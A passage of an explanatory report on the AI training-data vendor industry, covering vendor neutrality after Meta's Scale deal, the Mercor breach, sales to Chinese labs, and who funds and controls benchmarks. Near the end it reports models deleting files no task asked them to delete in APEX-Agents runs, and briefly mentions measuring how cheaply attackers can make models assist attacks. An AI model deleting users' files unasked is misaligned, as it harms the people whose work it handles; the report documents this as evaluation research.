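A vendor is neutral if it has no ownership or other ties that give it a reason to favour one customer over another. Neutrality differs from confidentiality, which means keeping customers' secrets. A neutral vendor can leak secrets by accident, and one owned by a lab might still protect all its other customers' data.

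Neutrality matters because vendors learn a lot about their customers' plans. Hovde, policy director at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, writes in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (2025) that successful vendors work closely with labs during training and can see which abilities the labs are trying to improve. An order for thousands of tax tasks, for example, would suggest that a lab is preparing a product for accountants.

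In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI division. This gave Meta conflicting interests. It would gain from Scale's profits, which depended partly on Meta's rivals continuing to buy, but it would also gain from knowing what those rivals were doing, which could be worth far more to Meta than its share of the profits.

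Large technology companies had ownership ties to Scale before Meta invested. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* lists the investment arms of Amazon and Nvidia among Scale's other investors. But Meta's stake was much larger, and Scale's former head now worked on Meta's models.

Reuters reported that month that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* attributes this to rivals' fear that strategic and technical information would leak. OpenAI also left, but said it had begun reducing its purchases before the deal. Hovde lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among Scale's major partners "until recently", which is weaker evidence that it left too.

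Ownership may not have been the only reason. Jackson (2025), in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*, notes that Scale had left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in publicly accessible documents, which could have happened under any owner. These reports contain no claim that Scale passed a customer's secrets to Meta, so Google's reported concern was about what might happen.

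Mercor gained from the departures. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Forbes that customers leaving Scale were already bringing a "huge influx of demand". People familiar with the business told The Wall Street Journal that Mercor's revenue had quadrupled since the deal by October 2025. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, because Mercor had only recently moved from recruitment into AI training and demand was rising across the industry.

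Scale shrank at first, laying off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, in July 2025 and ending the contracts of 500 contractors. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said the company had expanded its generative AI work too quickly. In early December 2026, Scale cut dozens more jobs in the team that supplies frontier labs, according to Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs*. Scale said it was still investing in that business and was reorganising the team to suit customers' changing needs.

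Scale has also turned to large companies and government agencies, and recently signed contracts with the Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher. Forbes reports that Scale's revenue should exceed $1 billion in 2026, which would be more than it reportedly earned in 2024, so the company survived the loss of major customers. But Mercor, which was much smaller than Scale in 2024, now has a far higher revenue run rate.

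### What the quick departures show

Reports that Google and OpenAI were leaving Scale appeared within about a month of the deal, which suggests that a large lab can redirect new orders quickly. Much of what Scale sold was people's time, and its contractors could sign up with other vendors. Labs also had alternatives, since Surge has contracts with a majority of the most valuable frontier labs, according to Contrary Research. Mercor's growth shows that at least one rival could take on a lot of work within months.

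A lab that leaves a vendor quickly may still spend a lot to do so. Suppose a lab believes there is a 5% chance that staying with a vendor will lead to a leak costing it $500 million. It should be willing to spend up to $25 million on moving. If it moves, outsiders can infer that it expected the move to cost less than $25 million, but they can't tell whether the cost was $1 million or $24 million.

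The reports also show when a lab stopped buying or planned to stop, but not when the replacement work became as good. None of them says whether any lab's training was delayed or its data got worse. OpenAI's departure is especially hard to interpret because OpenAI says it had already started to leave.

How hard it is to switch vendors probably depends on the product. A lab that buys doctors' hours can ask another vendor for doctors, but one that has built its training around a vendor's environments and tools may have to rewrite software. Hovde notes that vendors often develop such tools together with their customers, which makes switching harder. Switching is also easier when several vendors have the right specialists than when only one does.

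### The Mercor breach

According to Foody, some of the demand that left Scale went to Mercor. In March 2026, about nine months after the Meta deal, Mercor had a security breach that may have exposed several labs' secrets at once.

Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected when hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI services. It said it had acted promptly to contain the problem and had hired outside investigators (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It did not answer Nolan's specific questions about what the hackers claimed to have taken.

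The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks the total down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents.

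The Next Web reported that Mercor found that about four terabytes of data had been exposed, but attributed the breakdown of that data to court filings and the hackers. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported that Mercor had not validated the four-terabyte claim, so the figure is best treated as an allegation.

The size of the breach would be a poor guide to the harm anyway. Most of the alleged total is video and identity documents, which matter greatly to contractors but would be of little use to a rival lab. A few pages on how a lab chooses its tasks and writes its rubrics would add almost nothing to the total but could be worth much more to a competitor. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, written soon after the breach, says it was unclear how much training data or information about labs' methods had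 leaked.

The stolen material was allegedly on sale for $1 million, and the sellers could sell it more than once. Mercor was then paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, according to Kannegieter. If the material included even a few days' worth of finished tasks, a buyer would pay far less than the work had cost. Kannegieter worries that firms will invest less in expensive datasets if thieves can sell them this cheaply.

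After the breach at Mercor, Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI continued its current projects but investigated whether its training data had been exposed. Anthropic had not commented publicly when The Next Web reported on the breach. Meta owned almost half of another vendor, so it may have found stopping easier than OpenAI would have. But Meta's contracts with Mercor are private, and the difference could have other causes.

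Meta told The Wall Street Journal in April that its work with Mercor was still paused. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) stated in a headline that the breach had cost Mercor its business with Meta. According to The Information, Meta was not among the top customers that Mercor later named to investors. The list may have been incomplete, but it is consistent with Meta having stayed away. Mercor's run rate still tripled between early spring and November, so its growth did not depend on Meta.

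The first class action against Mercor came on 1 April 2026 and claims that the company's poor security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven such suits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). That is the latest published count, and courts may have combined or dismissed some since.

Most of the claims concern contractors' personal information, but the plaintiffs also allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. That would be a problem for the labs even without a breach, because they could receive data they had no right to use. Mercor called the claims speculative and said it complied with all relevant laws.

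### Secrets that leave with employees

Information can also reach a rival when a vendor's employee changes jobs. In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former Scale executive who had joined Mercor the month before. Scale alleged that Ling had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including Scale's strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor. According to Scale, Mercor's lawyer conceded that Ling still had the documents and was working on that customer's account.

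Surya Midha, a co-founder of Mercor, said Ling had told Mercor about old documents in a personal Google Drive, but that Mercor had never accessed them. Midha also said that Mercor had offered to have Ling destroy the files and that Scale had not yet replied. Scale objected that deleting the files would destroy evidence. A Mercor spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that October that the company would let the case play out in court.

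The suit mainly concerns Scale's business secrets, such as how it planned to sell to a customer. But a manager who knows a vendor's plans for a lab may also know what the lab is trying to build. A lab can forbid a vendor to share its documents, but it's much harder to stop the vendor's former employees from using what they've learned. Staff probably move between vendors often, because vendors compete for the same people. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) describes messages in which a Mercor recruiter offered micro1's employees cash signing bonuses.

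### Sales to Chinese labs

American vendors also sell to Chinese labs, which compete with the vendors' American customers. In August 2026, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian account of the investigation, names Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing among the sellers and Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the buyers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, published in November 2026, found at least nine American vendors that sell to Chinese labs.

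The $500 million figure is rough. Two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes, basing it on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. AfterQuery reportedly earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, about half of its revenue. Mercor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese customers, which would be at most $10 million for the quarter. At that rate, the two companies together would earn about $90 million a year from these customers, less than a fifth of the $500 million. Surge, Turing and smaller vendors would have to account for the rest, unless the estimate is too high.

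Even if that estimate is right, Chinese labs spend an average of about $83 million each. Hovde cites a report in Time that each leading American lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on such data. The two estimates are about a year apart and may not count the same things, but they suggest a large gap.

Some of these sales are of off-the-shelf datasets, which a vendor makes once and sells to many customers. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese labs have bought exactly the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work. This way they avoid paying for bad environments and using computing power to find out that they are bad. A study ChinaTalk cites found that a model's attempts at tasks take up more than 70% of the time in training in such environments.

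A lab can pay for exclusive rights, but these can cost four or five times as much. That price makes sense if the vendor would otherwise sell to four or five customers. Exclusivity also doesn't stop the vendor from using what it has learned. Surge's website advertises environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". Even without copying anything, these experts could avoid repeating mistakes they made while working for an American lab.

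Mercor's sales to Chinese customers have caused a dispute among the vendors. Ansari and a founder of Scale criticised Mercor for them in early December 2026, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Foody confirmed the sales but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Ansari competes with Mercor and would benefit if American labs stopped using it. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is seeking Chinese model developers as clients.

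Supporters of restrictions argue that the United States limits exports of advanced chips to China while allowing American companies to sell data that improves models. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) describes a report by Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a free-market advocacy group that wants targeted limits and closer scrutiny of federal contractors. Surge has worked for the US Army and Air Force and reportedly supplies Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, though Tencent disputes the listing. Congressman Michael McCaul has said that vendors should stop working for China if they want US government contracts.

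The advocacy group's report cites as evidence Kimi K3, a strong model that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026. One good model is weak evidence, because Moonshot could also have improved it with better algorithms, more computing power or Chinese data. The risk of dangerous abilities is a better argument for restrictions. ChinaTalk notes that coding environments can also help models find security flaws, and that biology environments could help with designing weapons.

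Opponents argue that a ban would cost American companies sales and might barely slow Chinese labs. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* claims that restrictions would raise costs for everyone and make customers abroad distrust American suppliers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the outcome. But Hovde, who wants firm limits on foreign access to sensitive work, also warns that overly tight rules could let foreign competitors dominate the data market and leave the United States with less insight into it.

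Chinese labs also have other suppliers. Appen, an Australian vendor, increasingly serves Chinese model builders, according to The Information, and China has its own data companies. The labs can train on answers from stronger American models too, which costs less than buying environments. An American ban would therefore probably work best for specialised products that few other vendors can make.

Writers also disagree about whether existing law is enough. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that policymakers can use existing law to stop the sales. Hovde, writing a year earlier, thought much of this trade fell outside the authority of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, though some datasets might contain technical knowledge the bureau already controls. Limits on data for cyberattacks and biological weapons would be easier to justify than a total ban,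 since a dataset about making slides poses little danger. But somebody would have to decide which coding tasks are dangerous, and many of them also teach ordinary programming.

### Whether buying from several vendors solves the problem

Labs already buy from several vendors at once, so they can keep training if one closes, raises its prices or is bought by a rival. They can also compare the vendors' work and threaten to move orders, which gives them more bargaining power.

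This does less for confidentiality. In an invented market, four labs buy from four vendors, and each vendor has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year. If breaches are independent, the risks are:

| Arrangement | Chance that a given lab is exposed | Share of its work exposed in one breach | Chance that all four labs are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab has its own vendor | 5% | All | Less than 0.001% |
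| All labs share one vendor | 5% | All | 5% |
| Each lab divides its work among all four vendors | 18.5% | A quarter | 18.5% |

Dividing the work among several vendors makes a leak more likely but can limit how much each leak reveals. Whether that is an improvement depends on what leaks. If the secrets are 10,000 separate tasks, losing a quarter of them is much better than losing them all. But if each vendor needs to know the plan for a new product to write suitable tasks, a breach at any one of them reveals the whole plan.

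A breach that exposes secrets from all the labs doesn't necessarily put any of them behind the others, but a new competitor who obtains the material could catch up with all of them. Breaches at different vendors may also be less independent than the table assumes. Mercor's breach came through software that thousands of companies use, so the same flaw could have affected several vendors at once.

Different vendors may use the same experts. One doctor can work through several vendors, and vendors sometimes hire from each other. A lab that orders heart-disease tasks from three companies might get them from the same small group of cardiologists. The lab could ask vendors how much their workforces overlap, but few would want to show a customer that their experts are also available elsewhere.

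A lab can reduce what each vendor learns by splitting an order so that no vendor sees its full purpose, or by having its own employees do the most sensitive parts. Hiding the purpose lowers the quality of the work, because experts write better tasks when they know what the model is for.

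## Who decides which abilities get tested

When labs order tasks from vendors, they choose what their models will practise. They may also be choosing which abilities anyone can measure, because they pay so many of the people who could write a test. The argument has four steps:

1. Hard tests of professional work need scarce experts to write and grade them.
2. Those experts work where someone pays them.
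3. Labs and their vendors pay the most.
4. Tests therefore mostly measure abilities that labs want to sell or that vendors can staff.

### What a hard test costs

OpenAI's GDPval shows that expert tests are expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues valued each of its 1,320 tasks by multiplying the hours it takes by the median hourly wage in that occupation, which gave an average of $391. Doing every task once would cost about $517,000, not counting review.

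Grading adds to the cost of testing. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, each model answered every task three times, and three experts compared each answer with a person's work, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages, so grading one model could cost up to $170,000. Grading all seven models could cost $1.2 million. A lab can easily afford this, but few university research groups can.

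Some hard tests are much cheaper to make. SWE-bench's problems and solutions came from public code, so volunteers had already done the expert work. *Self Building Benchmarks* (2025) proposes tests that people could update without rebuilding them by hand. The tests would be based on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. This approach would reduce the need for experts to write tests, but in fields such as medicine and law, someone qualified would still have to check the answers.

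### Who writes the tests

Labs and vendors are not the only ones who pay experts. Universities pay researchers who write tests as part of their jobs, and governments and charities fund others. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* names the makers of 31 benchmarks, or tests used to compare models, that Mercor runs:

| Subject | Companies only | University or non-profit involved |
|---|---|---|
| Professional work | 6 | 0 |
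| Long tasks and research | 2 | 1 |
| Coding | 5 | 5 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 1 | 5 |
| Images and charts | 0 | 3 |
| Instructions and long documents | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 15 |

Universities do well in subjects where their own staff have the expertise to write the questions, such as physics, but few employ investment bankers. Of the six tests of professional work, two come from OpenAI, two from Mercor, one from the legal AI company Harvey, and one from a partnership between micro1 and the law firm Crosby.

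Mercor chose these 31 tests, and a company that sells professional expertise might well prefer tests made by similar companies. Universities also lead tests of office work, such as TheAgentCompany, which has 175 tasks in a simulated software company. The claim that labs and vendors pay the most for tests is therefore plausible for professional work but doubtful for science and mathematics. No public figures show what each group spends.

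### How much American work the tests cover

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* measures coverage against O\*NET, which lists 18,797 tasks in 923 occupations. Mercor selected 29 benchmarks and had a language model match each prompt to every O\*NET task the prompt seemed to involve. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is.

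By this measure, the benchmarks cover 4.9% of tasks (924) and 23% of occupations (208). Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupations. Coverage is highest in computing and mathematics, where 29 of 36 occupations are covered, and much lower among healthcare practitioners, where 12 of 89 are. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage, although this figure also depends on a language model's estimates of how long each task takes.

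Most of a covered occupation's tasks may still be untested. The 208 covered occupations have an average of 4.4 covered tasks each, while the average occupation has about 20. Adding questions doesn't necessarily broaden coverage. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), 114 test items relate to economists' work but cover only two of the ten relevant activities.

Mercor's rules for selecting benchmarks affect the coverage it reports. It wanted benchmarks in which models do realistic work instead of answering questions, and which the best models had not yet mastered. Each benchmark needed at least 25 public tasks, but Mercor exempted its own APEX tests because it could read their private prompts. It also limited the number of benchmarks per job family, mainly because so many existing ones test software engineering. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list makes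 coverage look too low and that it cannot easily tell by how much.

It also has an interest in finding gaps, since it sells the experts and tests that could fill them. The coverage figure also depends on which tasks are in the total, and O\*NET includes physical jobs that a chatbot cannot do. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) kept only tasks that people in computer-based jobs can do on a computer and do more than once a month. That left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. If all 924 covered tasks were among them, coverage would be 43% instead of 4.9%. The true share is probably lower, since some covered tasks may be rare or belong to other jobs.

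### Independent evidence on coverage

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of this question from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, examined 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. Like Mercor's study, it used a language model to match tasks to O\*NET. Mercor says its own study followed this approach, so the two could share some errors. The model and two human annotators agreed on about 90% of a small sample.

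Their headline coverage is much higher, at 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills, mainly because their categories are much broader. These percentages match counts of 13 out of 23 job families and 35 out of 41 general skills, such as getting information. Under this method, a few spreadsheet tasks can count as covering a whole job family while leaving most of its O\*NET tasks uncovered.

The distribution of tests is more informative. Most test examples fall in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American jobs. Other jobs that people do largely on computers get little attention:

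| Domain | Share of work that is digital | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the focus on programming mainly to convenience, because researchers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check automatically. A rival explanation is that benchmark makers build what labs pay for. However, universities made many of these benchmarks without an order from a lab, and those benchmarks also focused on programming.

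Economic value, as well as convenience, seems to affect which tasks get tested. Mercor found that tasks in occupations with a larger total wage bill were more likely to be covered, even after allowing for how suitable the tasks were for AI. The benchmarks in its analysis cover many of a lawyer's tasks but hardly any of a legal secretary's or court clerk's, although AI could affect all three jobs to a similar degree. A clerk's work is probably also easier to check than a lawyer's. But part of this pattern comes from Mercor's own selection, which deliberately favoured economically valuable tasks and included its own tests of lawyers' work.

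Convenience therefore seems the better explanation for why programming dominates the tests, while paid demand seems to better explain which professions come next. Wang and colleagues found few test examples in law, but in May and June 2026, Harvey released a legal test with 1,749 tasks, and Crosby and micro1 released one with 140 tasks on editing contracts.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations by a published rule. It took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then looked for the five mostly digital occupations in each with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its work, weighted by importance and frequency, as work that could be done on a computer. The final list has 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

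A fixed rule makes it harder for a company to pick occupations in which its models do well. But ranking occupations by total wages also selects the largest markets for AI, so a company looking for customers would produce a similar list. Concern for the public interest could justify the same rule, since changes in these jobs affect many people.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work, and other professionals reviewed them. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Its models suggested corrections, but the professionals made the final decisions. Patwardhan and colleagues thank unnamed "vendor partners", so vendors had some part in the project.

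The test leaves out physical work, conversations with other people, proprietary software, personal data and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. The public tasks cover 26 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks considered. The prompts also supply most of the context, although finding out what a client wants can be a large part of professional work. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length.

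GPT-4o's work beat the human professional's in 12.5% of comparisons, and GPT-5's in 39.0%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in the original study, matching or beating the professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI published this win by a rival, which is good evidence that it did not rig the grading, but little evidence of whether the occupations were well chosen.

By 2026, Mercor was reporting much higher scores on the public tasks, along with lower ones on its own extended version:

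| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

The rise from 47.6% to 86.0% doesn't measure progress, because Mercor grades with a language model and reports an average score instead of a win rate against professionals. Scores may be lower on the extended version because its tasks are harder, or because labs had trained on tasks like the public ones. Claude Fable 5's move from last place to first is harder to explain by difficulty alone. Mercor sells private tests, so it would benefit if labs concluded that public scores are misleading.

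### How Mercor built APEX-Agents

The APEX-Agents test covers the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. According to *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), Mercor first surveyed 227 people in these jobs, all from its own marketplace, then used 256 experts from the same marketplace to build and review the test.

Teams of experts spent five to ten days on an invented project, such as planning a wellness company's expansion abroad. One person played the customer, and the others took roles such as partner and analyst. They produced emails, spreadsheets and slides as they worked, and each finished project became a "world" with an average of 166 files. Experts then wrote 480 tasks for a model to complete using those files, along with rubrics averaging about four criteria.

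The survey helps show what the test leaves out. Respondents spent only 47% of their time on core professional work, and most of the rest went to meetings, communication, administration and learning. Consultants spent 15% of their core time preparing and giving presentations. Yet only 11 of the 160 consulting tasks require a file of any kind, and only six tasks in the whole test involve creating or editing a presentation. In 422 of the 480 tasks, the model just replies with a message. This makes grading easier, so convenience affects paid tests too.

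The writers could try their tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them to make them harder. Other experts attempted 96 of the tasks from scratch. They found minor faults in about 10% and took an average of 1.37 hours per task, compared with the 1.70 hours the experts had estimated. Mercor then corrected similar faults in the other tasks.

Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, grades the answers. It agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 marks, but it was also one of the models tested, and it came first. It met every criterion in 24.0% of its attempts and GPT-5.2 did so in 23.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no model solved more than 13.4% of tasks in all eight.

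Later scores are difficult to compare with these. Mercor now lists a version with 240 tasks and three attempts at each. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran the test with different software and warns that its scores cannot be compared directly with Mercor's leaderboard, which uses the latest version and maximum reasoning effort. A higher score on the current leaderboard could reflect a better model, a changed test, or both.

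Mercor's APEX-Agents fits the argument about paid demand better than GDPval does. Mercor tested professions it already recruits from, and its customers want to sell models that are better at that work. Mercor also published all the original tasks, rubrics and software, so outsiders can check its work.

### What makes an evaluator independent

A company that pays for a test may influence the results as well as the subject. Four questions help judge an evaluator's independence:

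- Funding: does its income depend on companies whose models it tests?
- Ownership: who owns the questions and answers, and who else can see them?
- Access: can it test every developer's models on equal terms, without revealing the questions?
- Freedom to publish: can it release bad results and name its funders without permission?

Lab funding does not necessarily make an evaluator's scores wrong, and even a fully independent evaluator can use a bad test. Access to a lab's models can also make an evaluator more dependent on the lab, which may keep the questions it receives. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people cannot fully trust an evaluation unless it protects the evaluator's privacy as well as the lab's secrets.

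### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce 300 problems for FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions, except those for a planned set of 50 problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

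FrontierMath therefore did poorly on funding and ownership, but better on access to models. Its record on freedom to publish was mixed, because Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it received shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. In the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that contributors had not been told about the funding. Epoch said its agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it should have done so more systematically.

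OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Nobody outside the company could confirm this at the time. Researchers can partially check by comparing a model's score on the 50 problems with hidden solutions to its score on the rest, but 50 problems are too few to reveal anything but a large advantage.

Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025) acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath had reduced confidence in its models' scores. Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give companies equal access and disclose funders before release. These promises address the main complaints, but the case also supports the argument about money, because Epoch had approached several potential funders and the one that paid was a lab whose models would take the test.

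### Scale's leaderboards

In May 2024, Scale AI launched leaderboards called SEAL, which rank models in areas such as coding and mathematics. Its announcement, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), calls the company a third-party evaluator and promises neutral rankings. Scale paid for the tests and owned the private questions, so it could publish results without a lab's permission. But its main business was selling data to labs. SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024) reports that OpenAI, a Scale customer, came first in three of the first four rankings. OpenAI had some of the strongest models then, so these results aren't evidence of favouritism.

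*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* argues that a company supplying both human feedback and tests to AI labs has a financial reason to write tests that suit its customers, and that its raters may unintentionally favour models trained on their own work. To illustrate the second problem, the researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the raters at two data vendors. Each generated answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate model on each set of answers. GPT-4o chose the model trained on GPT-4o's answers in 50.7% of comparisons, while Claude chose that same model in 39.1%.

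Changing the evaluator therefore changed the result by more than 11 points, although neither evaluator had seen the test questions in advance. But both evaluators were language models, whose preferences may be more consistent than those of a large group of people. The experiment shows how the bias could arise but doesn't measure how large it was at Scale.

Scale's main safeguard is that a developer's model can normally appear on its leaderboards only the first time that developer encounters the questions. Scale Labs still states this rule. Scale also planned to show any exceptions in grey and to have trusted outsiders help review its work. The rule reduces leaks, but new models then need new questions, which makes scores from different years harder to compare.

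Scale AI added a leaderboard called SEAL Showdown in September 2025, after Meta bought almost half of the company. Scale says the leaderboard represents more kinds of people than rival rankings because votes come from its worldwide network of contributors. Some of these contributors may be ranking models they helped to train. A product manager told Bloomberg that voting is voluntary and unpaid, and that contributors get free access to advanced models. This shows that people will judge chatbots without wages, although a casual vote takes much less work than a legal rubric.

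### Arena and private testing

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows users two unnamed models' answers and ranks the models by users' votes. The public supplies the questions, so no single lab chooses them. The main dispute is about access to private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model, 27 in one case, and could choose which score to reveal.

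Choosing the best of many scores can reward luck. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each one's measured rating by 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* notes that people boast about leads of 5 to 20 points.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies favouring large labs. It says any developer may submit as many versions as LMArena has capacity for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. Cohere, whose researchers worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, had tested nine unreleased models that year, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Cohere also had an interest in the dispute because its latest model ranked 19th, according to The Logic. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that LMArena accepted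 some of the criticisms but disputed some of the numbers.

Choosing the best score from several versions lets luck raise a model's rating, even when every company follows the same rules. Arena could remove that luck by ranking each released model only on votes cast after its release. A company that tested 27 versions would still have learned which style Arena's voters prefer, but the released model's rating would reflect a real preference among those voters.

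### The comparison with credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually pay credit rating agencies such as Moody's to judge how likely they are to repay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed. Issuers could also ask several agencies for early opinions and choose the most favourable, much as a lab can test several versions of a model and publish only one score.

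The comparison is useful for understanding conflicts of interest, but it fails in three ways. First, a lab that buys training data does not directly buy a better place on the vendor's leaderboard. Several labs may be customers, and moving one up moves another down. Second, labs often want difficult tests because a low score shows them what to improve, whereas a bond issuer gains little from a low rating. Third, a borrower eventually repays or defaults, which provides a check on the rating, but no single event shows whether a score of 24% on legal and financial work was right.

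Regulators also oversee credit agencies, but AI leaderboards have no comparable oversight. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* suggests borrowing two practices from finance: publicly disclosing financial ties and setting up internal barriers between staff with conflicting duties. Both would be cheap, though barriers inside a vendor would not affect a test that a lab owns.

### Whether safety gets less testing

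None of the 31 benchmarks that Mercor runs mainly measures safety, meaning a model's tendency to avoid harm, such as by refusing to help with a biological attack. HealthBench Professional comes closest, because about a third of its 525 conversations are designed to provoke bad answers. The absence of benchmarks focused on safety supports the idea that saleable skills get more attention than safety, but Mercor's list covers what models can do, so it would probably omit safety tests even if many existed.

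The list of 43 benchmarks from Wang and colleagues can't settle the question either, because it includes only tests related to work. Some tests of dangerous abilities also stay private, since publishing them could help attackers. A fair comparison would count all the tests that labs and outsiders run on each new model, or the money they spend on them, but no such count is available.

Governments and non-profits are more active in testing models for harm than in testing professional work. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities. The research group FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost was alarmingly low for two of the four models tested. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), published in July, is the Oversight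 Board's first evaluation of language models. Meta created the Board to review Meta's content decisions, and the evaluation included Meta's models, so public-interest evaluators can also have ties to the companies they test.

Customers want some safety properties. A law firm has good reason to avoid a model that deletes its files, but it has less reason to pay for a test of whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon. Customer demand is therefore more likely to produce tests for file deletion, and outside funding matters more for tests of harms to people other than the customer.

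APEX-Agents includes a safety measurement that took little extra work. Vidgen and colleagues found that models deleted files in 36 of 30,720 attempts, although no task asked them to. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of these, about one in 180 of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 deleted nothing. The leaderboard ranks models only by how often they meet the rubric's criteria, so an unwanted deletion would lower a model's score only if it caused the model to miss a criterion.

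## Whether demand for human feedback will last

Vendors can influence what gets tested only while labs keep paying for expert work. Forecasters often conflate three claims about that demand: that labs will spend more on human data, that each improvement in a model will need less of it, and that people will remain necessary at some stage.

Suppose a lab spends $15 million on 100,000 hours of doctors' work, at $150 an hour, and its model gains 10 points on a medical test. A year later, better methods mean that another 10 points takes only 50,000 hours. If the lab now wants 30 points, it needs 150,000 hours, which cost $22.5 million. Its spending rises by half, even though each point takes half as much human work. If it wants only 10 points, its spending falls by half. People are necessary in both cases, but they would also be necessary if the lab needed just one doctor to write a page of principles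 each year.

Mercor's growth is therefore evidence only for the first claim. An experiment in which a language model writes good rubrics supports the second claim, but does not show how many rubrics labs will want.

### The "No Last Mile" model

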